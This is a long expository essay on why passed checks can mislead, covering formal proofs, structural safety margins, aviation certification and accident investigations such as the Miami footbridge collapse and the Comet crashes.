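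Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to disable it unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft slid on a wet runway without its wheels turning, the software disabled reverse thrust as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A proof that the software met its requirement would still have succeeded. Jackson argues that engineers should state such requirements in terms of what matters in the world, in this case whether the aircraft is on the ground, because they would then be more likely to question the assumption that the wheels turn whenever it is.

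The problem has become more pressing since AI systems began to write machine-checked proofs on their own. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of problem 124 from an online collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was valid, but the statement lacked a condition from an earlier version of the question and was much easier without it. The harder version remained unsolved. In January 2026 AI systems solved problem 728 from the same collection with little human help. Erdős's wording of that problem was also faulty, and people first had to work out what he must have meant.

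Mathematicians noticed these discrepancies because many of them were reading the statements closely. A company that has AI prove thousands of properties of its software may not have enough people to read the statements that closely. If the AI also translates the requirements from English into formal statements, it can make mistakes that even a better proof assistant would not detect. If one statement in 50 were mistranslated, about 20 of 1,000 valid proofs would establish something other than what the company wanted.

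### Faults that nobody planted

All these measurements depend on someone knowing, or later discovering, what the faults were. A crack trial tests only the kinds of crack its designers chose to put in the specimens, and even these may differ from real ones. AFGROW warns, for example, that notches cut with electric sparks are poor substitutes for fatigue cracks in eddy-current trials. If a check finds 90% of the kinds of fault that were planted, but a fifth of real faults are of other kinds that it always misses, it finds only 72% of real faults, and the trial would not reveal the difference. Audits of AI models with planted faults have the same limitation.

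Running a program for longer finds faults that nobody thought to plant, but only those that cause an error during the test. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs represented about 20 years of real operation. A fault of the kind Littlewood and Strigini described, which causes an error about once in 5,000 years, would have had less than one chance in 200 of appearing in that test. Knight and Leveson would also have missed any fault that their trusted program shared with all 27 others.

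Engineers can try to estimate the number of undiscovered faults by comparing two checks. If each finds 80 faults and they have 64 in common, the second has found 80% of what the first found. If the checks are independent, the second should have found 80% of all the faults, so there must be 100 in total. Together the checks have found 96, which leaves four undiscovered.

But this estimate can be badly wrong when the checks are dependent. In the earlier example with 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones, each check also finds 80 faults, but both checks find about 73 of the same ones. The calculation gives a total of about 88 faults. Since the two checks have found 87, the engineers would conclude that about one remains, when there are 13.

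## Structural design: margins, codes and independent checking

Like software testers, structural engineers can't count the faults their checks have missed. But they can make a beam stronger than their calculations require, and the extra strength compensates for many mistakes that nobody ever finds. They have to decide how much strength to add, and what to do about mistakes too large for any reasonable margin.

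### From one safety factor to several

The simplest margin is a single safety factor. If engineers expect a load of 80 on a beam and give it a strength of 150, the factor is about 1.9. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics*, this one number had to cover every uncertainty in older codes. That is crude, because engineers can calculate the weight of a floor fairly accurately but can only guess how many people will crowd onto it.

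Newer codes, including Europe's common design standards (the Eurocodes), use partial factors to allow for each source of uncertainty separately. Engineers start with a cautious "characteristic" load, which the real load will probably stay below, and a "characteristic" strength, which most of the material will exceed. Under CEN's *EN 1990* (2002), which sets out the basis of the system, they then normally multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, though each country may choose other values. They also divide the material's strength by a separate factor.

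For example, suppose a floor weighs 40 units and may carry a crowd weighing 20. The design load is 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 20 = 84. With a material factor of 1.2, the floor needs a characteristic strength of about 101. Engineers count a helpful permanent load, such as the weight that holds a roof down in the wind, at no more than its characteristic value, and they ignore helpful variable loads. Applying a single factor to every load would exaggerate the helpful loads as well as the harmful ones.

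CEN explains that committees set most of these factors to match a long tradition of building, and seldom used full probability calculations because data were often lacking. The margin therefore rests largely on the record of earlier structures that stayed up, which is a reasonable basis for designing another ordinary office block but a weaker one for a new kind of bridge.

### The reliability index

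To compare designs, engineers use the reliability index. Let *R* be the strength of a member and *E* the load on it, both uncertain. The margin is *R* − *E*, and the member fails if the margin is zero or less. The index β is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation:

β = μ / σ.

Suppose strength has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and load has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. The mean margin is 70. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The index is 70/18, or about 3.9, so the mean margin is about 3.9 standard deviations above failure. If strength and load both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of failure is about 5 in 100,000.

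Unlike the single safety factor, the index depends on how much the material's strength varies. If the standard deviation of the strength rose to 30, the safety factor would still be 1.9, but the index would fall to 2.2 and the probability of failure would rise to about 1.3%, some 260 times higher.

CEN recommends higher targets and more independent checking where a failure would do more harm. The table gives the targets for a 50-year period and the corresponding failure probabilities.

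| Consequences of failure | Example | Target index | Failures per 100,000 | Who should check the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse | 3.3 | 48 | The designer |
| Medium | Office building | 3.8 | 7 | Someone else, under the firm's own procedures |
| High | Concert hall | 4.3 | 0.9 | A different organisation |

The beam in the example just meets the target for an office building, if its figures are for a 50-year period. The targets are partly economic. *Target Reliability*, from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), describes them as a balance between the cost of extra material and the losses it prevents, but says this balance becomes controversial when lives are at stake.

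CEN calls these probabilities "only notional" and uses them to set factors and compare designs, so the figure for office buildings is not a prediction that 7 in 100,000 will collapse. The probabilities are notional partly because they depend on the far ends of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. For simplicity, the committees assumed that variable loads follow a normal distribution, although they acknowledged that one designed for extremes would be more appropriate. The Gumbel distribution is a common model for the largest load in a period. If the load in the example follows it, with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of failure rises from 5 to about 45 in 100,000.

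JRC, the European Commission's research centre, compared structural members designed under the rules of 20 countries and found that their calculated reliability varied widely and sometimes fell below the target. But the figure is notional mainly because it leaves out human error.

### Gross errors

Suppose a design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an undetected gross error, such as a forgotten load or a misplaced decimal point, and such an error makes the structure collapse one time in ten. By the same reasoning as in Ord and colleagues' formula, this adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of collapse, twice the calculated risk of 5 in 100,000.

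The total risk is about 15 in 100,000. Making the beam strong enough to cut the calculated risk tenfold would lower the total only to 10.5, assuming the extra strength did not reduce the risk from gross errors. Finding half of the gross errors would lower it to 10. A modest improvement in checking can therefore reduce the total risk as much as a large increase in the calculated margin.

In practice the margin protects well against small mistakes, but engineers have to find the large ones. If a mistake removes a fifth of the beam's average strength, the probability of failure is still only about 1.3%. If it removes half, the beam is more likely to fail than not.

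Surveys suggest that large mistakes cause more structural failures than bad luck with loads or materials. In the 1970s Matousek and Schneider studied 800 failures from insurance companies' files and concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. Love (2011) cites their research to claim that gross errors cause 80 to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other structures. If that is right, structures fail five to ten times as often as they would without such errors. Britain's Bragg report, from the same decade, found hardly any failures caused by problems beyond the technology of the time.

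Data on American bridges give a different impression. Equipment World's *ASCE offers study on causes of bridge failures between 1989 and 2000* describes an analysis of more than 500 failures. Floods and scour, where flowing water washes soil from around a foundation, accounted for almost 53%, and collisions and overloading for another 20%. Design errors were among the remaining causes. These shares depend on where and when people collected the data. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* points out that New York State, which kept one such database, probably reported its own failures more diligently than other states did, and that severe floods in 1993 sharply increased the count.

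The two kinds of survey also classify causes differently. One engineer may blame a flood for a collapse that another blames on shallow foundations. STRUCTURE magazine argues that every structural failure is fundamentally a human failure, because materials obey physical laws and can't make mistakes. That definition attributes 100% of failures to human error, so it doesn't help engineers decide what to check. The surveys support the weaker conclusion that a calculated failure probability omits a large part of the real risk.

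Studies of structural failures don't show how often designs contain errors, because they leave out flawed designs that didn't fail. Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, notes that the risk of dying because a structure fails in use is very low. So if gross errors are common, checkers must find most of them or margins must absorb them.

### Whether success leads to thinner margins

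A safety margin that has never been needed can look wasteful. Henry Petroski, an American engineer who wrote widely about failure, argued that long success leads designers to trim their margins until something collapses. According to American Scientist, he drew on Paul Sibly's 1977 thesis on large metal bridges that failed when engineers extended existing methods to new situations. Before each collapse, designers had been making bridges longer or more slender, trusting their analysis more, or reducing the safety factor.

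A record of success can mislead builders because a structure's physical behavior changes with its size. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) cites Galileo's stories of ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had carefully enlarged them from smaller ones that worked. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-sections that carry the weight increase only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. Other effects can also grow from negligible to decisive. Wind destroyed the slender Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in 1940, after many bridges had stood without such trouble. Those bridges were weaker evidence about a longer and lighter bridge than about bridges like themselves.

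Sibly and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart. Discover lists the bridges as the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and the West Gate (1970), with gaps of 28 to 33 years. Petroski attributed the pattern to the time it takes a new generation of engineers to replace the one that remembers the last disaster.

The dates are strikingly regular, but there are only five, chosen from a much larger number of failures. A reader's letter in American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009) points out that a windstorm had already destroyed a suspension bridge at Wheeling in 1854. That date doesn't fit the cycle, but it is consistent with the idea that engineers forget, since wind brought down another suspension bridge 86 years later. According to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*, Sibly and Walker themselves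 offered the timing as "a point for discussion" and not as a serious observation.

*Bridge into Troubled Waters* (Geophysical Institute) reported Petroski's forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000. This forecast is a fairer test of his theory than a pattern found afterwards. *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) gave footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. London's Millennium footbridge had closed in 2000 because it swayed under its first crowds, but it didn't collapse. After a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, Discover suggested that the predicted disaster had arrived seven years late. That bridge was a steel truss from the 1960s, not the new cable-stayed type in Petroski's forecast. If both cases count as successful predictions, the theory could hardly have been proved wrong.

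The claim that engineers thin safety margins after repeated success doesn't depend on a 30-year cycle of collapses, and it is more plausible than the cycle. It resembles risk compensation by a whole profession, in which engineers treat each bridge that stands as a passed check. But the evidence is still mostly selected collapses. To show that thinner margins caused them, researchers would also have to count the bridges that stayed up even though engineers designed them with the same growing boldness.

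### Load tests and spare load paths

A load test is one of the few checks that can reveal a gross error without repeating the calculation. Suppose engineers load the example beam to 110 and it holds. They can then rule out any strength below 110, and the calculated probability of failure drops from about 5 in 100,000 to about 5 in a million. The test would also almost certainly expose any mistake that had halved the beam's strength. However, about one in 260 correctly designed beams would fail the test.

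Many tests are gentler, such as those CEN lists for finished structures, which include measuring how far a structure bends under load or how it vibrates. They can show that a floor is less stiff than its designers calculated, but stiffness is only indirect evidence of strength. Even a severe load test covers only the kind of load applied, on the day of the test. It won't show how the structure will stand up to wind or to 30 years of corrosion.

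Engineers can also design a structure to survive the loss of one member, which requires another path for the load. The targets in the Eurocodes apply to individual members. If a bridge has 12 members, each with a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing, and losing any one would bring it down, the bridge's chance of failing can be as high as 60 in 100,000. With a spare path, one failure may leave a damaged bridge that can be closed and repaired. A spare path also protects against causes of failure that nobody thought of, which no calculation for a particular load can do. UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990* shows that the newer version of the standard includes robustness among its basic aims. But a spare path doesn't help if the same design error has weakened both paths.

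### Independent checks and the Florida bridge

For structures whose failure would have the worst consequences, CEN normally prefers measures such as having a different organisation check the design over increasing the design loads by a further 10%. This makes sense if gross errors are the main danger. But the second organisation has to do its own analysis, or it may miss a bad model like the one behind the loss of the Sleipner oil platform in 1991.

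The standard also allows engineers to use a smaller material factor, and so a thinner safety margin, if inspection is stricter than the rules require, because better inspection should keep the overall reliability the same. If the inspection works less well than they assumed, it may miss faults in a structure that has less margin to withstand them.

A footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed even though its design had been independently reviewed. The most detailed account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Florida's transport department required an outside review because the bridge was of an unusual type, a concrete truss with a single row of diagonal members. The designer, FIGG, had planned to have another of its own offices check the work, so its price included nothing for an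 outside firm. Louis Berger first offered to do the review in ten weeks for $110,000, while two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work in seven weeks for $61,000.

Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure, but did not analyse the stages of construction or the joints between the truss members and the deck. The firm nevertheless certified that the plans met all the requirements, which included checking the structure during construction. The engineer later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that the agreed time and budget didn't allow it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope of the contract.

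The builders cast the main span beside the road and moved it onto its piers on 10 March 2018. It had to carry its own weight until they built a second span and joined the two. Five days later a joint at its north end gave way, and the span fell onto the traffic below, killing six people. FIGG had designed the joint for a sliding force of less than 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Government engineers who modelled the bridge after the collapse found that the design should have allowed for about 1,800 kips. FIGG had also overestimated how much force the joint could resist. The government engineers calculated that it needed almost four times as much steel across it.

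The reviewer had therefore not checked the stage at which the bridge failed. Omitting the joints mattered at least as much. One of FIGG's own models of the finished bridge gave a force of about 2,000 kips on this joint, but FIGG did not use the result, and NTSB could not determine why. Even a reviewer who modelled only the finished bridge might well have found the error by checking its joints.

Checks on the reviewer failed too. The transport department had rejected Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges in 2013, but its website wrongly listed the firm as qualified. FIGG did not ask for the official letter, and the department did not consult its records when it received the certificates. The department's manual also did not specifically require reviewers to check every joint.

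After that, the main chance of preventing the deaths was to act on the cracks. Workers heard a loud crack on 24 February, when they removed the temporary supports, and the damage became much worse after the move. Eventually some cracks were more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG decided to retighten the steel rods in one of the diagonal members. It regarded this as restoring an earlier state, not changing the design, so it did not seek another independent review. The tightening added more sideways force to the joint than clamping force. The bridge fell while a crew was working on the rods, with the road below still open. Once the joint failed, nothing else could carry the load, although FIGG had treated the bridge as if it had a second load path.

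NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* lists the causes as the design errors, the inadequate review, and the failures to recognise what the cracks meant, to have the repair plan reviewed and to close the road. It does not list trust in the certificate, though the certificate may have made the people involved less worried about the cracks. The case is therefore strong evidence that an independent review can miss a fatal error outside the part it examines, but much weaker evidence that passing the review made anyone careless.

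## Aviation: certification, inspection and service experience

Airliner designers must show that the aircraft would survive the failure of any single part on any flight, unlike the Florida footbridge, which collapsed when one joint gave way. They must also show that dangerous combinations of failures are extremely rare. No test can directly establish how rare they are, so manufacturers rely on calculation, inspection and decades of experience with similar aircraft.

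### The one-in-a-billion requirement

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often a failure may happen according to how much harm it could do. The table gives the limits from the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
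| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, so a calculated rate of three in a billion can still pass. The FAA calls the lowest rate "extremely improbable", meaning the failure is not expected to occur on any aircraft of that type during its entire service life.

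Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains why regulators limit each possible catastrophic failure to less than one per billion flight hours. In the 1970s, airliners had about four accidents per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted to reduce accidents caused by systems from four to less than one per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total. An aircraft with 300 such failures could therefore meet every individual limit and still exceed the overall target threefold.

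The FAA does not accept a calculated failure rate below one in a billion as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however low its calculated rate, unless the failure is physically implausible or would matter only in extremely rare conditions.

Manufacturers use a system safety assessment to argue that they meet the requirement. Engineers list each system's functions and work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. For each catastrophic outcome, they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and calculate how likely each combination is. They also look for causes that could make several components fail at once, such as a burst tyre, a leak onto neighbouring equipment or a mistake in a shared specification. Finally, they combine the assessments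 of each system to evaluate the whole aircraft.

One of the FAA's examples shows how the calculation depends on checks made in service. A component fails once in 10 million hours, so it has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing on a flight of two and a half hours. Its backup fails four times in a million hours. Mechanics test the backup only every 1,000 hours, and nobody would notice a failure between tests, so it has up to a 0.4% chance of having already failed. Multiplying the two chances gives up to a one in a billion chance per flight that both fail. The FAA would still reject this design, because it accepts at most a 0.1% chance that such a hidden failure is present. Testing every 100 hours would reduce that chance to at most 0.04%.

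The assessment relies on more generous assumptions about people. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics make mistakes. Manufacturers can assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response isn't too much work. They should consult pilots and other specialists about this, and may have to confirm it in a simulator. But in the experiments on automation, people often overlooked information in plain view, so a calculated probability of one in a billion is less certain than it looks if it depends on a prompt human response.

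### Software without a failure rate

A fault tree requires a failure rate for each component. Manufacturers can measure how often pumps and valves break, but software doesn't wear out, and Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can run a program long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours.

Manufacturers use "development assurance", which means planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code. The usual standard for software, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for programs whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. At the higher levels, developers must do more, such as tracing every requirement to the code and measuring how thoroughly their tests exercise the code.

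Engineers may not treat a level as a failure rate by entering "level A" in a fault tree as one in a billion. In effect, the calculation covers hardware and assumes that a properly developed program has no dangerous faults. This avoids inventing a number, but it doesn't show how much safer a level A program is than a level B one, the kind of question that Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers could not avoid. Following the process also doesn't correct a wrong requirement, like the one for reverse thrust at Warsaw.

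### Failures that nobody thought possible

Most catastrophic failures on an airliner require several components to fail on the same flight, so engineers calculate the rates of these failures largely by multiplying the components' failure probabilities. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, points out that engineers who assume independence can do this calculation without testing the components together. He argues that redundancy thus lets engineers claim far more reliability than they could ever observe.

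In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean because the aircraft had flown into volcanic ash. The engines restarted at a lower altitude, and the crew landed safely. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. The crew crash-landed with almost no control, and only some of the passengers survived.

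The industry had considered both events practically impossible, so airlines taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault, and nobody had trained crews to fly without hydraulics. This is unusually direct evidence that confidence in a calculation led people to leave out a precaution that would have been useful when the calculation turned out to be wrong.

Current FAA guidance addresses the problem by counting several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but engineers can only rule out common causes that they think of, and before 1982 nobody had thought of volcanic ash.

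### From safe life to damage tolerance

Metal fatigue weakens aircraft structures gradually. For a long time, engineers dealt with this by giving each part a safe life. They loaded specimens repeatedly to find when cracks formed, subtracted a margin to set the safe life, and retired the part before it reached that limit. This works if parts in service resemble the specimens, but a scratch or corrosion can start a crack much earlier. Fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comets within four months in 1954.

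Fail-safe design adds a spare load path, as in some bridges. This protects against early cracks, as long as someone notices the broken member before the other one fails.

Damage tolerance is the approach behind the US Air Force's inspection schedules, which assume that a crack is already present. Engineers calculate how fast it would grow, often using Paris's law:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*.

Here *a* is the length of the crack and *N* the number of load cycles, such as flights. Δ*K* measures how much the stress at the tip of the crack varies in each cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants for the material. With *m* = 3, a common value for metals, a stress 10% higher than expected makes the crack grow 33% faster. Engineers then schedule several inspections between the time the crack first becomes detectable and the time it becomes critical.

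Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical size and inspectors look every 4,000 flights, so each crack gets three inspections. If each inspection independently finds 80% of the cracks, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of them. In practice the chance of detection rises as the crack grows, but repeating a fairly poor check still turns it into a good one.

If 10% of cracks lay where the method could not detect them, for example beneath another layer of metal, inspectors would miss all of these and 0.8% of the rest, or about 10.7% of all cracks. Doubling the number of inspections would only reduce this to just over 10%. A different method that could detect the hidden cracks would help far more.

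The inspection schedule also depends on the calculation of crack growth. If cracks grow twice as fast as expected, they become critical after only 6,000 flights. Half of them then get two inspections and half get only one, so inspectors miss 12% of cracks instead of 0.8%, even if none are hidden.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

In April 1988, an 18-foot length of upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant was killed, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the accident to show how a reasonable engineering belief can turn out to be false.

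Boeing had designed the fuselage to be fail-safe. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares, so that a growing crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, releasing the cabin pressure without endangering the aircraft. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, because Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin opened safely, as they had predicted. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, and found no major cracks.

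The test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years making short flights in warm, salty air. Poor bonding had let salt water between its metal sheets, where corrosion pushed the sheets apart and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivets. They then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not contain. Engineers had known about such small cracks, but they believed none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections.

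Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one caused by a belief that proves false although engineers had good reasons to hold it. He contrasts it with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small, familiar faults combine in a way nobody could foresee. A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice in the same form, and engineers learn little about the components from it. An epistemic accident will probably recur until someone finds the mistaken belief, but engineers can then correct it everywhere. Epistemic accidents are also more likely in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience to draw on.

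The Aloha 243 accident was probably avoidable. The industry already knew that bonding faults in some early 737s led to cracks, and the NTSB called the airline's maintenance programme deficient. Aloha replied that it had complied with the FAA's requirements. Engineers may well have been wrong about how cracks join up, but better maintenance could still have caught the corroded joint in time.

Downer anticipates this and says his argument doesn't depend on the case, since engineers will inevitably hold some well-founded beliefs that are false. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't show how many accidents result from such beliefs, and he accepts that many other accidents are avoidable. An unforeseen failure also doesn't have to end in disaster. The Aloha aircraft landed even though it had lost far more of its fuselage than its designers had allowed for.

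### Downer's aviation paradox

*What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, by Downer, argues more broadly that high reliability is hard to prove in advance. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers need tests and models that include everything important that happens about once in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they have to include events that are ten times rarer. Downer calls this progression the "march of nines", after the digits in 99.99% and 99.999%. Long before the target reaches one failure in a billion hours, the main danger is something that nobody thought to test. More testing of the same kind doesn't remove this danger, because engineers use their existing beliefs to decide which conditions to test.

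By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build an airliner whose critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Yet Downer infers from accident records that airliners achieve this. He calls this contradiction the "aviation paradox" in *Rational Accidents* (2024). According to a book review on LSE Blogs, commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown, and the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year.

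He answers that tests and calculations were only part of how the industry made aircraft safe. Manufacturers then kept the same basic design for decades and changed it slowly. They were late to adopt composite materials, for example, because much of what they knew about how aluminium sheet ages and breaks would no longer have applied. As similar aircraft flew more hours, investigators studied each crash and close call, and engineers corrected the unexpected problems. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft takes 50 to 70 years.

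Regulators cannot fully enforce these habits. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a minor modification of an old one, but someone has to judge which modifications are minor. The habits are also expensive, and managers can't show in advance what each one is worth. Managers who believe that safety comes from tests and certificates may see slow change and costly investigations as waste. Trust in checks could then reduce safety even if inspectors work as carefully as ever.

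### How much credit assessment deserves

The FAA gives assessment more credit than Downer does. It has kept the numerical limits that regulators derived for Concorde because, in its view, service experience has shown that they work in combination with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. The two partly agree, since the FAA accepts that the numbers are not sufficient evidence and Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital. They disagree about how much of the safety record each practice explains, which is hard to determine from history because manufacturers used all the practices at once.

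Littlewood and Rushby's work on "possibly perfect" systems suggests another way assessment might help. If a simple system probably has no dangerous faults, engineers do not have to anticipate every rare event that might expose one. But much of the evidence that it has none must come from earlier systems of the same kind, so this argument also depends on a stable design.

Service experience alone can't explain the record either. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 330 years to reach a billion hours. When a new type enters service, its safety must come from what it shares with older types, from its assessment, or from both.

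When the Boeing 787 entered service in 2011, its lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners of its size. In 2013 the NTSB's chairman said that Boeing's assessment had predicted battery smoke less than once in every 10 million flight hours, but two cases had occurred in the fleet's first 100,000, at least 200 times the predicted rate. The mostly composite fuselage was also a major change, yet no 787 crashed in the model's first ten years of service. Assessment and testing had apparently worked well for the fuselage and badly for the batteries, and the estimates alone would not have revealed this difference.

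### Technologies without such a record

Downer concludes that other industries cannot easily copy aviation's success and that we should doubt similar claims of reliability for systems such as nuclear reactors. One reason is that there are too few reactors to accumulate operating hours quickly. If 25,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, together they reach a billion hours in about 13 years. It would take 400 reactors running day and night about 285 years, and their designs differ. Learning from failures also requires that society can bear them, and a reactor accident can do far more damage than a crash.

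Developers of a new technology can adopt aviation's fault trees and development standards, but not the experience behind them. They can deploy the technology on a small scale first, change one thing at a time, report close calls, and limit the damage a failure could do. Until they have a service record, they should also avoid claiming that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. On this view, AI developers are in a particularly weak position because they often replace a model within months, and experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

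### Whether the aviation system is holding

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the panel were empty. Early reports indicated that bolts were missing, which Downer found more worrying than an exotic failure. Fitting bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft, so this was an ordinary mistake that routine checks should have caught, rather than an epistemic accident.

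The NTSB confirmed in 2025 that the plug had left Boeing's factory without its four bolts. Workers had opened it to allow a repair to nearby rivets, but nobody made the required record, so no inspector knew to check it afterwards. Even a highly skilled inspector would therefore have had no chance of catching the mistake. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and criticised the FAA's surveillance of the company.

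Downer sees the failure and the 737 MAX crashes as signs that Boeing's culture has declined and that its managers are less willing to make the expensive choices that built its record. The NTSB's findings support the charge of poor management, but they don't show that the company's broader design decisions have become worse. Downer himself warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases.

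Accident counts are not yet enough to settle the matter. According to LSE Blogs, 2016 was the sixth year in a row in which scheduled airlines in the United States had no fatalities. The run ended in 2018, when a fan blade with a fatigue crack broke on a Southwest Airlines 737 and a passenger died. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. These accidents had little in common with each other or with the door plug failure.

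Fatal accidents are now so rare that chance dominates the yearly figures. If the world averaged five a year, about nine years in ten would have between two and eight. If the average then rose by half, only about one year in three would have more than eight. A gradual decline in quality at a manufacturer could therefore continue for years before it showed in crash statistics. Faults found before they cause a crash are more informative. After the Alaska Airlines accident, inspectors reportedly found badly bolted door plugs on other aircraft too.

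## Accident investigations: decisions that rested on a passed check

Accident investigators can often find out why people thought a system was safe, which crash statistics don't record, because they can read the test results and question the people who relied on them. They have done so for seven accidents between 1954 and 2024. Before the Comet crashes and the CrowdStrike outage, engineers tested something that differed from what went into service. The designers of the Sleipner A platform and the Boeing 737 MAX made a wrong assumption in their analysis. Before Challenger and a British Nimrod aircraft were lost, NASA and the people responsible for the Nimrod took earlier safe flights as evidence of safety. The operator of the Titan submersible did not act on signs of damage that its monitor had recorded.

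### Tests that did not match real use

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so the pressure difference across its cabin walls was about 50% greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland built two sections of the cabin and tested them to twice their working pressure. The company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this test would not later fail from fatigue.

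By the middle of 1952 engineers were becoming less sure, so in July 1953 de Havilland began to apply the working pressure repeatedly to the front test section. The section withstood a total of 18,000 cycles before a crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company wanted each aircraft to last about 10,000 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

But engineers had already tested this section's strength by loading it about 30 times to pressures between the working pressure and twice that. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When they released the pressure, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched corners, and this compression slowed the growth of cracks in the later fatigue test, which improved the section's result. Cabins in service had never carried such high pressures. The section was also only part of a cabin, with a stiff bulkhead closing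 its open end near the windows, and the court's technical advisers could not tell whether this had made it stronger or weaker.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and two months earlier its cabin had passed a test at a third above the working pressure. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator looked for possible causes and ordered many modifications, but its only recommendation against fatigue concerned the wing. De Havilland's designers still thought that 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21 people.

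Government engineers then put a complete cabin in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly to simulate flights. The cabin had already made 1,230 real flights, and it burst after the equivalent of 1,830 more. The failure again started at the corner of a window, where the engineers estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, an average over two or three inches of metal. The court concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba accident. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no definite answer about the Naples accident because nobody could recover the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

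The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed what was then good engineering practice. British rules later required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. This requirement corrects both differences between the specimen and the aircraft.

A single specimen would have been weak evidence even without them. The court heard that, at high stress, the most durable of several structures built to the same drawings may last at least nine times as long as the least durable. If the test section was among the most durable, a cabin that lasted a ninth as long would have failed after 2,000 flights.

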